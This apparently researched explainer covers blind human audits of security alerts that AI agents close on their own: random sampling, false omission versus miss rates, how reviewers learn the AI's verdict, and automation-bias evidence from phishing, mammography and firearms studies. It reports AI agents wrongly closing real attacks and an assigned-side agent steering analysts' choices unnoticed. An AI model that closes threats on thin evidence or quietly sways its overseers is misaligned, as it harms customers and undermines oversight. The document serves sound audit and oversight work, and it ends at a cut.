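# Blind human audits of cases closed by AI: sampling, disagreement rates and reporting to customers

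## What is an AI-closed case, and why does it need a separate check?

A blind human audit checks an AI system that closes cases by itself. Human analysts reinvestigate a random sample of the closed cases without knowing what the AI concluded, and the audit measures how often their verdicts differ from the AI's. Most documented practice comes from computer security, where AI now settles many of the warnings that used to go to a person.

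Security software watches an organisation's laptops, servers, email and user accounts, and raises an alert whenever something looks like an attack. The team that investigates these alerts is called a security operations centre (SOC). Many organisations buy this work from a managed detection and response (MDR) provider, whose analysts watch many customers' networks around the clock.

### From alert to closure

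*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) includes an example alert, "Unfamiliar sign-in properties", from the systems of Sophos, a British security company and MDR provider. Someone has logged in to an account in a way that does not fit its history. It could be an employee with a new laptop or a thief with the employee's password.

Before anyone judges an alert, software converts alerts from different tools into one format, drops duplicates, groups alerts that seem to belong to the same attack, and ranks what is left. A case is one of the resulting single alerts or groups.

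In *Sophos AI Agents*, Hovor describes two AI agents that then take over the case. An agent is a program that carries out a chain of steps without a human prompt at each one. The first agent identifies the users, machines and processes involved, checks whether the activity is a penetration test (a mock attack that the customer has ordered), links related detections and assigns a severity, which determines whether the case needs an analyst's review. For cases that go further, the second agent plans an investigation, runs queries and revises the plan based on the results until it has enough evidence for a verdict. For the odd sign-in, it might look up the reputation of the internet address, the user's earlier logins and what the account did in the following hour. A single alert can take more than 100 separate calls to a language model, according to UnderDefense's *AI SOC in 500 Real Incidents*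 (2026), an MDR provider's account of its own system.

A case is closed if the AI judges it harmless and ends it without human review, and escalated if the AI passes it to an analyst. The operator can partly control which cases the AI closes. In Elastic's security software, automatic closure is off until the customer turns it on, and then applies only to alerts that the AI classes as false positives with a confidence above a threshold the customer has set. Soldatov (2024), in *Will AI replace SOC analysts?*, explains that Kaspersky, another MDR provider, keeps some detection rules away from its AI altogether because even a small chance of filtering out one of those alerts is unacceptable.

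### How much AI closes

Sophos (2026) published figures in May from a year of running AI agents in its MDR service, which has 40,000 customers. AI handled 52% of cases from start to closure without human intervention, within limits that analysts set and keep adjusting. Analysts still took cases that depended on business context, had high stakes or involved unfamiliar attacker behaviour. The 52% probably includes some real threats that the system dealt with on its own, since Sophos describes it as a measure of all the work AI does autonomously. The share of cases that AI closed as harmless is therefore at most 52%. The release gives no error rate for these closures.

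Other reported figures are much lower or much higher. Soldatov put the share of alerts that Kaspersky's "Auto-Analyst" handled in 2024 at about 30%, while UnderDefense says its AI closes 95% or more of investigations as false positives and sends the rest to a person. An older machine-learning system that Turcotte and colleagues built at Sophos closed 61% of alerts over six months. These figures shouldn't be read as a trend, because one provider counts alerts and another counts cases, and a system that receives the raw stream has far more obvious noise to close than one that receives only what earlier filters let through.

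Not every SOC works this way. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that security teams spend most of their time on reactive triage and gathering data by hand. Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* reports that AI has had real success in filtering out noise, but that very few organisations have had a meaningful return from letting it decide and respond alone. It also cites an estimate that 67% of security events in the average corporate SOC sit in an unaddressed backlog. This backlog matters when judging AI closure, because the realistic alternative is often no investigation.

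### Why the errors stay hidden

When the AI escalates a case, an analyst investigates it and records whether it was an attack. If the case was harmless, the analyst loses some time, but the SOC learns that the AI was wrong. Closed cases don't get this check. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so any attack behind it can proceed undetected.

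The SOC's own records are not much help in checking a closure, because the label they hold comes from that closure. In the workflow that Turcotte and colleagues describe, any alert that does not go into an investigation immediately counts as benign. Anyone who searches the database for wrong closures will find only those that somebody has already corrected.

An attack often sets off several alerts, and the AI has to get all of them wrong to miss it entirely. During six months of live use at Sophos, Turcotte and colleagues found that all but two of the security events behind wrongly closed alerts had also raised other alerts, which the system classified correctly. The two exceptions came to light only afterwards. D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, a vendor's argument against its rivals, is therefore a little too bleak when it describes the error as invisible until a breach review works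 back to the first sign of the intrusion and finds it among the closed alerts. Still, waiting for an attack to surface is less reassuring when a quiet attack raises a single alert, because no other alert can reveal it and this kind of attack is also the least likely to surface by itself.

Machine learning researchers call the general problem "selective labels". *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as arising when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. One of its examples is predicting reoffending from data on pre-trial release. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody learns what that person would have done outside. The paper argues that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here. They would fail in a SOC if the AI closed every alert of a certain type, because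 the analysts would have no verdicts on that type and reweighting their verdicts on other types would not produce any.

The hidden errors may also follow a pattern. Tsegai and colleagues replayed the logs of a staged four-day attack and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts, with known answers, to five common designs of AI agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Every design closed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. The closure rate depended heavily on whether the agent's searches found anything. One design, ReAct, in which each search result guides the next step, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned some. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but the agents tended to treat it as a reason to close. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct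 closures and 211 wrong ones, which would have looked alike without the answer key.

In the same experiment, two of the designs had the AI review its own verdicts before finishing, and both introduced more errors than they fixed. The first corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the second corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Review by a separate agent worked much better. In the researchers' own design, AIDA, one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may well do better in any of these designs. But the researchers could compare the designs because they already had the correct verdicts. A SOC handling live alerts doesn't have them, so it needs another way to establish which verdicts are correct.

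### One week, two error rates

In a hypothetical week, 10,000 alerts arrive, and each is a separate case. The AI closes 9,500 and escalates 500. Of the 100 alerts that are real attacks, the AI escalates 81 and closes 19.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 81 | 419 | 500 |
| Closed | 19 | 9,481 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

How bad are the 19? That depends on what one divides them by. The **false omission rate** is the share of closed cases that were real threats:

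19 ÷ 9,500 = 0.2%

The **miss rate**, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of all real threats that the AI closed:

19 ÷ 100 = 19%

So 99.8% of the closures were correct, even though the AI missed almost one attack in five. A customer cannot work out the share of attacks missed from the first figure alone, or from a similar advertised figure such as the 99.93% "benign alert closure rate" of the security company Rapid7 (2025).

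The false omission rate is lower than the miss rate mostly because attacks are rare. It equals the miss rate times the share of attacks among all alerts, divided by the share of alerts that the AI closes. Here that is 0.19 × 0.01 ÷ 0.95, or 0.002. When only 1% of alerts are attacks, the false omission rate will be small however poor the AI is. A program that closed all 10,000 alerts without reading them would be right 99% of the time but would miss every attack.

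The 95-to-5 split in the example matches what UnderDefense reports. The 1% share of real attacks is harder to pin down because it depends on where in the pipeline one counts. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the alerts of a working SOC in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. According to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), there were between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. At that rate, the example's week would contain a single attack, and closing everything would be 99.99% correct. By Soldatov's count, 32,294 of Kaspersky's 431,512 alerts in 2023, or about 7.5%, were connected to genuine incidents.

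The gap between the two rates also appears in real test results. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, and 99.3% of its closures were benign. The best of the five simpler designs missed 40.4% of them, yet the published scores imply that about 92% of its closures were correct. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in that test. If they had made up 1%, as in the example, an AI that missed the same 40.4% could still have reported that about 99.6% of its closures were correct.

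In practice, the SOC doesn't have the bottom row of the table. Once its analysts have worked the 500 escalated cases, it knows that 81 were attacks, but it doesn't know that the 9,500 closed cases include another 19. If a check on the closed cases estimates the false omission rate at 0.2%, the SOC can estimate the number of missed attacks as 0.2% of 9,500, which is 19. The miss rate is then 19 out of 19 + 81, or 19%.

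Blind re-work is a way to get that estimate. An analyst investigates a closed case from scratch, without seeing the AI's verdict or reasoning, or knowing that the AI closed it. Somebody then compares the analyst's verdict with the AI's.

Sampling alerts for human review is older than AI agents. *APHRODITE*, a paper on reducing false alarms, describes an earlier alert classifier by Pietraszek that regularly forwarded randomly chosen alerts to the analyst instead of processing them itself. The older Sophos system likewise sent people a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, which yielded a false-negative rate of 1.36%. Kaspersky's team double-checks about 10% of its Auto-Analyst's verdicts, mainly to find missed threats.

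The same need arises wherever AI closes cases. When a bank's AI closes an alert about possible money laundering, no investigator looks into the payments, and the bank may never learn if they were criminal. When a platform's AI clears a post that a user reported, the post stays up and no moderator reads it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation, financial auditing and medical testing among the fields where researchers have found selective labels. In medical testing, a patient whom the doctor does not send for a test has no result that could show the doctor was wrong.

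## How is a blind re-work carried out?

The best-documented procedure for blind re-work comes from the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory checks its firearms examiners, who judge whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. In ordinary checks, a second examiner can read the first one's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification, the laboratory hides both, so the second examiner has to start again from the evidence.

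A SOC can copy most of this procedure, but not the way Houston selects cases. Managers there choose the cases for blind verification themselves, and the error rate in a hand-picked set can't be used to estimate the error rate in the remaining cases.

### From the list of closures to a locked verdict

The audit coordinator knows which cases are in the audit, so the coordinator should not be one of the analysts who re-work those cases. The coordinator first lists every case the AI closed in the period, including any that a customer or analyst has since reopened. Leaving out the reopened cases would exclude the errors that someone has already noticed.

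The coordinator then draws the audit sample at random, following a rule written down beforehand that sets the period, the number of cases and the time of the draw. Without such a rule, someone who dislikes the first sample can draw another. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes a script at the MDR provider Expel that read the day's work from the case system and picked the sample. On a typical day, it picked 20 of about 500 alerts. People had handled those alerts, but the method works equally well for cases closed by AI. In *Introducing AQL (Acceptable Quality Limits) for Cybersecurity*, a guide from the security company Wirespeed, MalcomVetter warns against sampling only easy cases or only those likely to contain problems. Picking suspicious cases may well uncover more errors, but the result would overstate the error rate for all closures.

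Each drawn case is then copied under a new number. The copy keeps the original alert and the links to the logs but leaves out the AI's verdict, notes, confidence score and closed status, which the coordinator stores where the analysts can't open them. It should also leave out the severity rating if an AI assigned it, as one of Sophos's agents does.

The copy enters the ordinary queue, and whichever analyst takes it investigates with their own searches. If the AI that closed the case also assists analysts, the coordinator should turn it off for blind re-work, because an analyst who starts from its draft isn't giving an independent opinion. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI "companion" in a working SOC, measured how much of the AI's draft text the analysts reused in their own tickets.

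When the analyst has finished, the system stores the verdict and the evidence for it, and blocks later edits. In Houston, the firearms manager documents both examiners' conclusions before the two may discuss them. The analyst also needs a way to record "cannot tell". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on mock cases that the same laboratory planted among its real ones. Examiners never gave a wrong definite answer, but they called about 40% of the comparisons inconclusive, even though the laboratory knew the correct answers. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor. A SOC that counted such answers as agreement with the AI would overstate the agreement rate, so the coordinator should decide how to count them before the first case goes out.

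If the locked verdict is "real threat", the analyst starts the normal response at once and finishes the audit later, because delay gives the attacker more time.

### From a disagreement to a correction

The coordinator compares the locked verdict with the stored one. Any difference counts towards the raw disagreement rate, but it doesn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the AI and the analysts disagreed outright on seven tickets. Each time, the AI's draft called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign, but only one of the seven was a clear AI error. In that ticket, a computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a machine's internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses the same service, and the AI wrote as though it had found the malware on the machine. In other tickets, the suspicious traffic had already been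 blocked before the analyst looked, and the analyst treated that as a reason to close. A SOC can avoid many of these disputes by defining in advance whether a blocked attack counts as "malicious" or "benign".

Adjudication settles the remaining disagreements. In Houston, the two examiners first discuss their reasons and try to agree. If they can't, a third examines the evidence independently. Of the first 40 completed blind verifications, eight led to discussion and none needed a third examiner. One weakness of this method is that a junior examiner may give way to a senior one. It also suits an AI poorly, because the AI's side of the discussion would be either its stored notes or a new justification written on request.

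*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used blind relabelling instead of discussion to resolve disagreements in a test of software that judges whether a chatbot has given in to a request it should have refused. The software and the first human label differed on 84 responses. Reviewers labelled all 84 again, seeing only the request and the response, and agreed with the software on 18. Relying on the first human label would have meant counting those 18 as software errors.

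A SOC can do the same by giving a second analyst the evidence without either verdict. But if second analysts receive only disputed cases, they know somebody saw a threat in each one. Adding some cases on which the AI and the first analyst agreed removes that clue.

When adjudication confirms a missed threat, the SOC reopens the original case and tells the customer what happened, when the AI closed the case and what the attacker may have done since. In *AQL*, Reynolds describes a strict version of this at Wirespeed, where a missed threat triggers an immediate email to everyone at the customer who uses the platform. A single miss in the sample also fails the whole batch, and people then review every case from that time window.

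Last, the coordinator records why the AI was wrong, which requires the AI's searches as well as its conclusion. Tsegai and colleagues had both for their three-agent design, AIDA. AIDA missed seven attack alerts, and in four of those investigations at least one search had returned nothing. An entry such as "wrong verdict" would have hidden that pattern, so the coordinator records a specific fault that an engineer can fix, such as "Search returned no records, and the AI took this as evidence of harmlessness."

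### How blinding leaks

Learning what the AI decided about a case does more harm to a blind audit than learning that the case is being audited. Houston's examiners knew when they were doing a blind verification, but not what the first examiner had concluded, and they still reached different conclusions in a fifth of the cases. If a SOC audits only closed cases, an analyst who recognises an audit case also knows that the AI called it harmless.

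Analysts can recognize a planted case from small clues. Houston also plants mock cases in most of its departments, and Hundl and colleagues found that analysts spotted 51 of the 861 completed. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's. Several blood kits had consecutive case numbers and arrived together. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that they had almost identical drug samples, and one examiner saw the quality division's name in an item's custody record. In a SOC, similar clues include a block of new case numbers, a batch that arrives at six every morning, or the coordinator's name in the case history. The remedies are also similar. The coordinator can release the copies one at a time, give related cases to different analysts, and create the copies under the account that normally creates cases.

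A case's age is harder to disguise because the analyst needs the true time of the alert to search the logs. If escalated cases normally wait two hours, the analyst will notice one that is nine days old. The coordinator can avoid this by having cases re-worked within the normal range of waiting times, if practical. Otherwise, the coordinator can reissue some escalated cases of the same age, so that an old case could be one the AI closed or one it escalated.

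The logs of a reissued case can also reveal that an attack was real, because someone has usually responded by resetting a password or disconnecting a machine from the network. The analyst must therefore see only the evidence available when the AI finished with the case, whether the AI closed or escalated it.

AI-written text can also survive in the evidence. At the software company Elastic, AI agents investigate alerts and assemble the case before an analyst opens it, so removing the final verdict would still leave a file that an AI had selected and described. Elastic's agents also look up how analysts closed other alerts from the same detection rule in the previous 30 days. During a re-work, such a lookup could return the earlier closure of the case under audit. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a similar failure with AI reviewers. Its researchers removed every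 figure and earlier verdict from the instructions, but the instructions listed two files that contained the figures. In later rounds they left the report under review among the files and told the reviewer to work out the result before reading it, which they concede is not blinding. The safe method is to build the copy from the raw alert and logs rather than delete things from the finished case.

Even when every trace of the AI's verdict has been removed from a case, the analyst can infer the verdict if the queue holds only closed cases. In the hypothetical week with 9,500 closed cases, 0.2% were real attacks, so if the coordinator draws 200, the sample contains 0.4 attacks on average. An analyst who knows that all 200 were closed could answer "harmless" every time without looking and would usually make no mistakes. If the 200 are mixed with the 500 escalated cases, 81 of which were attacks,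 about one case in nine is a real attack, and the analyst has a reason to investigate each of them. Mixing the cases adds no work, because the analysts have to handle the 500 anyway.

Expectations can push experts the other way too. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a firearms test in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the sample gun. Some examiners assumed that at least one had to match. On the three difficult bullets, about 19% of all answers were false matches. The paper also gives other possible causes, including unclear laboratory policies, so these errors can't all be attributed to expectation.

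A random sample of all alerts would contain too few escalated cases to make a useful mix. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports that Intezer's analysts evaluate a random 5% of everything its AI processes. The AI escalated 3.81% of alerts in 2024, so about 96 in every 100 sampled alerts would be ones it had not escalated. Escalated and fresh cases therefore have to make up a much larger share than they would by chance. The coordinator keeps a hidden tag on each case so that the added ones can be left out of the error rate for closures. Houston similarly marked its test bullets with ultraviolet ink that examiners couldn't see.

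Analysts sometimes phone the customer, which can also expose the audit. Houston tells the police officer whose name is on a mock request, so that the officer doesn't reveal the test when an examiner calls. SOC staff who answer customers' questions need the same warning.

The coordinator can test the blinding by asking analysts to guess the AI's decision after they lock their own verdict. If they guess right much more often than the mix of cases would explain, some information about that decision is reaching them. Houston gave a gift card to anyone who correctly identified a mock case and explained how they spotted it, with a $1 penalty for a wrong accusation. This produced useful reports but also made analysts hyperaware of the programme, so asking for a guess after the verdict is probably better for a SOC.

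### How long to wait

Early re-work helps because logs are still available, which many systems delete after a fixed period, and because a missed attack has had less time to spread. If an attack like the four-day one that Tsegai and colleagues replayed began on a Monday, a sample drawn the next morning might catch it under way, while one drawn the following Monday would be too late. But this benefit is limited to the cases in the sample. In the hypothetical week, the closures include 19 attacks, and the audit would find fewer than one on average.

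An analyst who re-works a case later can use information that the AI lacked. For example, an internet address with a clean record on Monday may appear three weeks later in a published list of addresses that attackers used. The analyst is then more likely to establish what happened, but the comparison is less fair to the AI, whose verdict may have been reasonable on Monday's evidence. If the audit doesn't separate later evidence from what was available to the AI, its results can't show whether a wrong verdict came from poor investigation or bad luck.

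One solution is to re-work each case promptly and check it again later. The coordinator saves the logs and the results of reputation lookups when drawing the sample, and an analyst re-works the case within a day or two. A month later, software checks the addresses and files in the saved cases against new threat information and sends any matching case back to an analyst. The SOC counts these later discoveries separately. It also counts cases whose logs were already gone, because quietly replacing them with easier ones would bias the sample.

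UnderDefense's *AI SOC Analyst* (2026) describes a weekly schedule. Experienced analysts sample 10–20% of the AI's verdicts on Monday, engineers change rules or prompts on Wednesday, and the team scores the same sample again on Friday. The Friday check can show whether a fix works on the cases that prompted it, but a new sample is needed to test it on others.

### One case from draw to adjudication

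Suppose an accountant's sign-in on Monday morning triggers the alert "Unfamiliar sign-in properties". The AI finds that the IP address has a clean reputation and that the accountant has logged in from the same country before. It searches for new mailbox rules, gets no records, and closes the case as harmless with 94% confidence.

On Tuesday the coordinator's script draws the case from Monday's closures. A copy of the case gets a new number and includes the original alert and access to the logs up to the moment of closure. The 94%, the AI's notes and the "closed" status are only in the sealed record. The copy joins the queue between two escalated cases, and an analyst opens it an hour later.

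The analyst checks the address and the earlier logins and finds nothing alarming there either. The analyst then searches the mailbox log and finds a rule, created shortly after the login, that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address. The analyst records "real threat" and waits for the system to lock the verdict before ending the open sessions, disabling the rule and calling the customer.

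The script reports a disagreement. A second analyst receives the logs without either verdict, and without the record of the response, which would reveal the first analyst's answer. This analyst also finds the rule and asks the customer's IT department, through the coordinator, whether the accountant created it. The accountant did not, so the adjudicator records a missed threat, and the case counts towards both the raw disagreement rate and the confirmed error rate. If the accountant had set up the rule while travelling, the case would have counted only towards the raw disagreement rate.

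The coordinator then opens the sealed record and finds the cause, a search for the accountant's display name in a mailbox log that uses account numbers. The SOC can now look for other cases closed after the same faulty search, which may matter more than this one case.

### Ordinary review and what providers describe

By contrast, reviews under the *AI Decision Review Guidelines* in the ADK runbooks, a public set of procedures for AI security agents, are not blind. Analysts check a small random sample of closed and escalated alerts from the past 24 hours. The form begins with the AI's decision, such as "Auto-closed alert as False Positive", and its confidence if available, followed by "AI_Decision_Correct: Yes / No". An analyst reviewing the accountant's case would therefore start from a verdict of harmless, 94% confidence and a tidy explanation, and would have to find a reason to object.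 In *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of firearms casework, the odds of disagreement were about five times larger when the second examiner was blind.

The form also can't be used to calculate an error rate unless someone separately records how many cases the analysts checked. Analysts have to fill it in when they find a discrepancy or something to improve, but the details of an agreement are optional.

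The guidelines are good for improving the AI, though. They have categories for the cause of an error, such as missed context or misread log data, and a space for the specific fact the AI lacked. An analyst who can see the AI's reasoning may also notice a bad step that happened to lead to the right verdict, which comparing verdicts would not reveal. A SOC could get both benefits by having analysts fill in the form after they lock their blind verdicts.

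Expel's current system is another example of ordinary review. Its triage agent never closes an alert, and Expel describes its staff as "expert editors who validate conclusions". The staff have authority over the outcome, but they start from the agent's conclusions.

No security provider appears to document blind re-work publicly. Several describe their sampling in some detail but don't say whether the reviewer can see the AI's verdict, as with Intezer's weekly 5% sample, Wirespeed's batches and UnderDefense's Monday sample. Soldatov says Kaspersky selectively reviews verdicts from both its human analysts and its AI, which would provide a ready-made mix of cases, but doesn't describe what the reviewers see. Dropzone AI, which sells an AI analyst, has people audit samples to judge whether its decisions match what an expert would decide. They could do this by working each case afresh or by reading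 the AI's answer and agreeing with it.

*AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes how the Swiss provider InfoGuard automatically selects cases at random, places them in a separate review queue and requires reviewers to complete a checklist. Because the queue is separate, reviewers know at least that they are doing an audit. At CrowdStrike, analysts "review, validate, and score agent decisions", so they probably see those decisions during the review. Any of these companies may hide more from its reviewers than its published material shows, but a customer would have to ask to find out.

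## Does hiding the AI's verdict change what reviewers find?

Hiding the AI's verdict takes work, and it is only worth doing if reviewers who see the verdict find fewer errors. The main worry is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes this as a tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them. Experiments in security and medicine have found a strong effect. The evidence on hiding one human reader's verdict from another is more mixed.

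### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's own AI agent for sorting emails that employees report as suspected phishing, in which the sender poses as someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money. The agent normally closes the emails it judges non-malicious, and analysts review only the rest. In the trial, analysts judged both kinds.

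The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each worked through 25 emails, using screenshots, the email's text and a list of its links, and called each one malicious or not malicious. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- The 52 analysts in the Control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The 56 in the Aware group saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation. The five emails with a "malicious" verdict came first. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
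- The 59 in the Blind group also saw the emails with a "malicious" verdict first, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting an attack earned four times as many points as correctly clearing a harmless email.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors to see whether analysts would catch them. Bono changed the verdict on ten malicious emails to "not malicious" and gave each an explanation that suited a harmless email of the same type. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a real one. Bono also gave five harmless emails a false "malicious" verdict. Every queue contained one planted error of each kind.

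| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's error | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, wrongly "not malicious" | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Attack, correctly "malicious" | Missed the attack | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly "not malicious" | Raised a false alarm | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly "malicious" | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |

Each analyst had one planted miss to catch, so the first row means that about 26 of the 56 Aware analysts let the attack through, compared with about 9 of the 52 in the Control group. The Control group missed the planted emails and the other attacks at nearly the same rate, so the planted emails were no harder, and the Aware group missed more of them because it saw the wrong verdict and explanation. But seeing a correct "not malicious" verdict helped the Aware group raise far fewer false alarms on harmless emails.

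The "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect on the analysts' answers. The Aware group also spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the Control group, and Bono concludes that they were not rubber-stamping those verdicts. That may be right, but the trial had only one false "malicious" verdict per analyst, too few to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points. People do sometimes follow an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with only nine readers, inexperienced readers rated 63% of certain harmless brain scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when an AI had marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated the same share as unremarkable either way.

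Analysts in Microsoft's Blind group didn't know that an AI had sorted their queue. Bono used this group to separate the benefit of the agent's sorting from that of its verdicts and explanations. On the original 93 emails, 83% of the productivity gain came from letting analysts skip the emails the agent judged harmless. The order also hinted at the agent's verdicts, since four of the first five emails were attacks and only one of the next 20 was. In a blind audit, the order of cases should reveal nothing about the AI's verdict, so the Control group is the better comparison, despite the Blind group's name. Bono's published error rates by type of verdict cover only the Aware and Control groups.

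### Is it worth reviewing what the AI called harmless?

Bono thinks that reviewing emails the agent has judged "not malicious" takes time and adds little protection, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. The trial supports this for reviewers who could see the verdict, though even they caught 54% of the planted misses. The Control group, who did not see it, caught 83%, which suggests that much of the problem came from showing the verdict rather than from the review itself.

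Suppose 1,000 closed emails include 50 attacks, the same proportion as in the trial. At the rates Bono measured, reviewers who see the verdict would find 27 of the attacks and raise 133 false alarms. Reviewers who don't see it would find about 41 and raise about 330. If adjudication then removed all the false alarms and kept the real finds, the estimated false omission rate would be 2.7% with the verdict shown and 4.1% with it hidden, compared with a true rate of 5%.

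Bono may still be right about everyday triage, because blind review of every closed email would use up most of the time the agent saves. But an audit covers only a sample, and its purpose is to find out how often the AI is wrong. An analyst in the Aware group who couldn't tell whether an email was genuine, and knew that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, would usually score best by accepting the verdict. That is sensible when clearing a queue, but in an audit it would record the AI's own answer as if a person had confirmed it.

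The gap between 46% and 17% might be different with real errors. Bono planted the false verdicts on attacks that the agent had recognised. An attack that fools the AI may also be harder for people to spot, in which case blind reviewers would miss more than 17%. On the other hand, a real AI explanation is about the actual email, so it could be more persuasive than a borrowed one.

### Influence that reviewers don't report

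A trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026 suggests that it wouldn't work well for a SOC to leave the verdict visible and ask its analysts whether it influenced them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts, working with an AI agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional client, a farming cooperative, and recommend whether to expand or end it.

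The analysts faced four choices that each had two defensible answers. One, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

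Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 86% is not an error rate, because these were judgment calls with no single right answer, and an analyst who followed the agent every time may have done good work. Most security verdicts are either right or wrong, such as whether someone stole the accountant's password, and an analyst can find evidence in the logs that a verdict is wrong. The farming data contained no such evidence. The researchers had also told the agent to argue for one side, and the analysts were new to the subject. The trial is therefore not a basis for predicting how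 often a SOC analyst would accept a wrong closure.

A well-written justification is poor evidence of independent work. An analyst who reads the AI's notes and then writes "clean address, familiar country, no mailbox rules" may believe the reasoning was their own, and a manager reading the ticket couldn't tell whether it was.

The four choices also affected the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations just from the options the agent had favoured along the way, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. An AI could similarly influence a security investigation by choosing which account to check or how far back to search. That is another reason to build the audit copy from the raw alert and logs.

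### Second readers in hospitals and crime laboratories

A far larger comparison of blind and open review comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision, and others hide it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices using records from 1,119,191 women.

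When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the first reader's decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. But cases where the first reader did not recall the woman are a closer parallel to those closed by AI, and hiding the decision made almost no difference in those cases. The researchers estimated that blinded second readers would recall 2.33% of these women at their first screening, and unblinded readers 2.32%.

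This is the best evidence that hiding a harmless verdict may achieve little. It may differ from the Microsoft result because the first readers passed about 95% of women, so seeing one more "not recalled" gave the second reader little information. The Aware analysts at Microsoft saw a written explanation as well as a verdict. The explanation may have caused much of the harm, though the trial can't separate the two effects. Cooper and colleagues had to compare centres that already worked differently. First readers recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they had no earlier decision to see, which suggests that the centres differed in other ways.

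Results conflict on whether blind second readings reduce missed cancers. Cooper and colleagues estimate that screening caught about 82% to 83% of cancers whether or not the second reading was blind. They cite a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues in which screening caught 83% with blind second readings and 76% without. The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed, so each extra disagreement led to more tests. In England, other readers settled disagreements before any recall.

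*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice from an apparent AI had a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%, so a SOC can't solve the problem just by giving the audit to its senior staff.

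The largest difference between blind and open checks by people comes from crime laboratories. In the firearms study *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of proposed conclusions when they worked blind and 12.5% when they did not. Scurich and Albright report that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second. These were real cases without an answer key, so nobody knows how many of the extra disagreements exposed an error.

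Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" when it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. They quote a firearms examiner who wrongly reported a match in a proficiency test. The examiner said that a colleague had verified the conclusion "independently, but not blinded", and had agreed without further discussion.

Blind reviewers miss things too. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that an independent second examiner would contradict 81% of missed fingerprint matches and repeat the other 19%. When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they repeated about 30% of their misses. A different reviewer is therefore less likely to repeat a miss than the original one, but an audit still has to allow for its reviewers' errors.

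### What blinding costs

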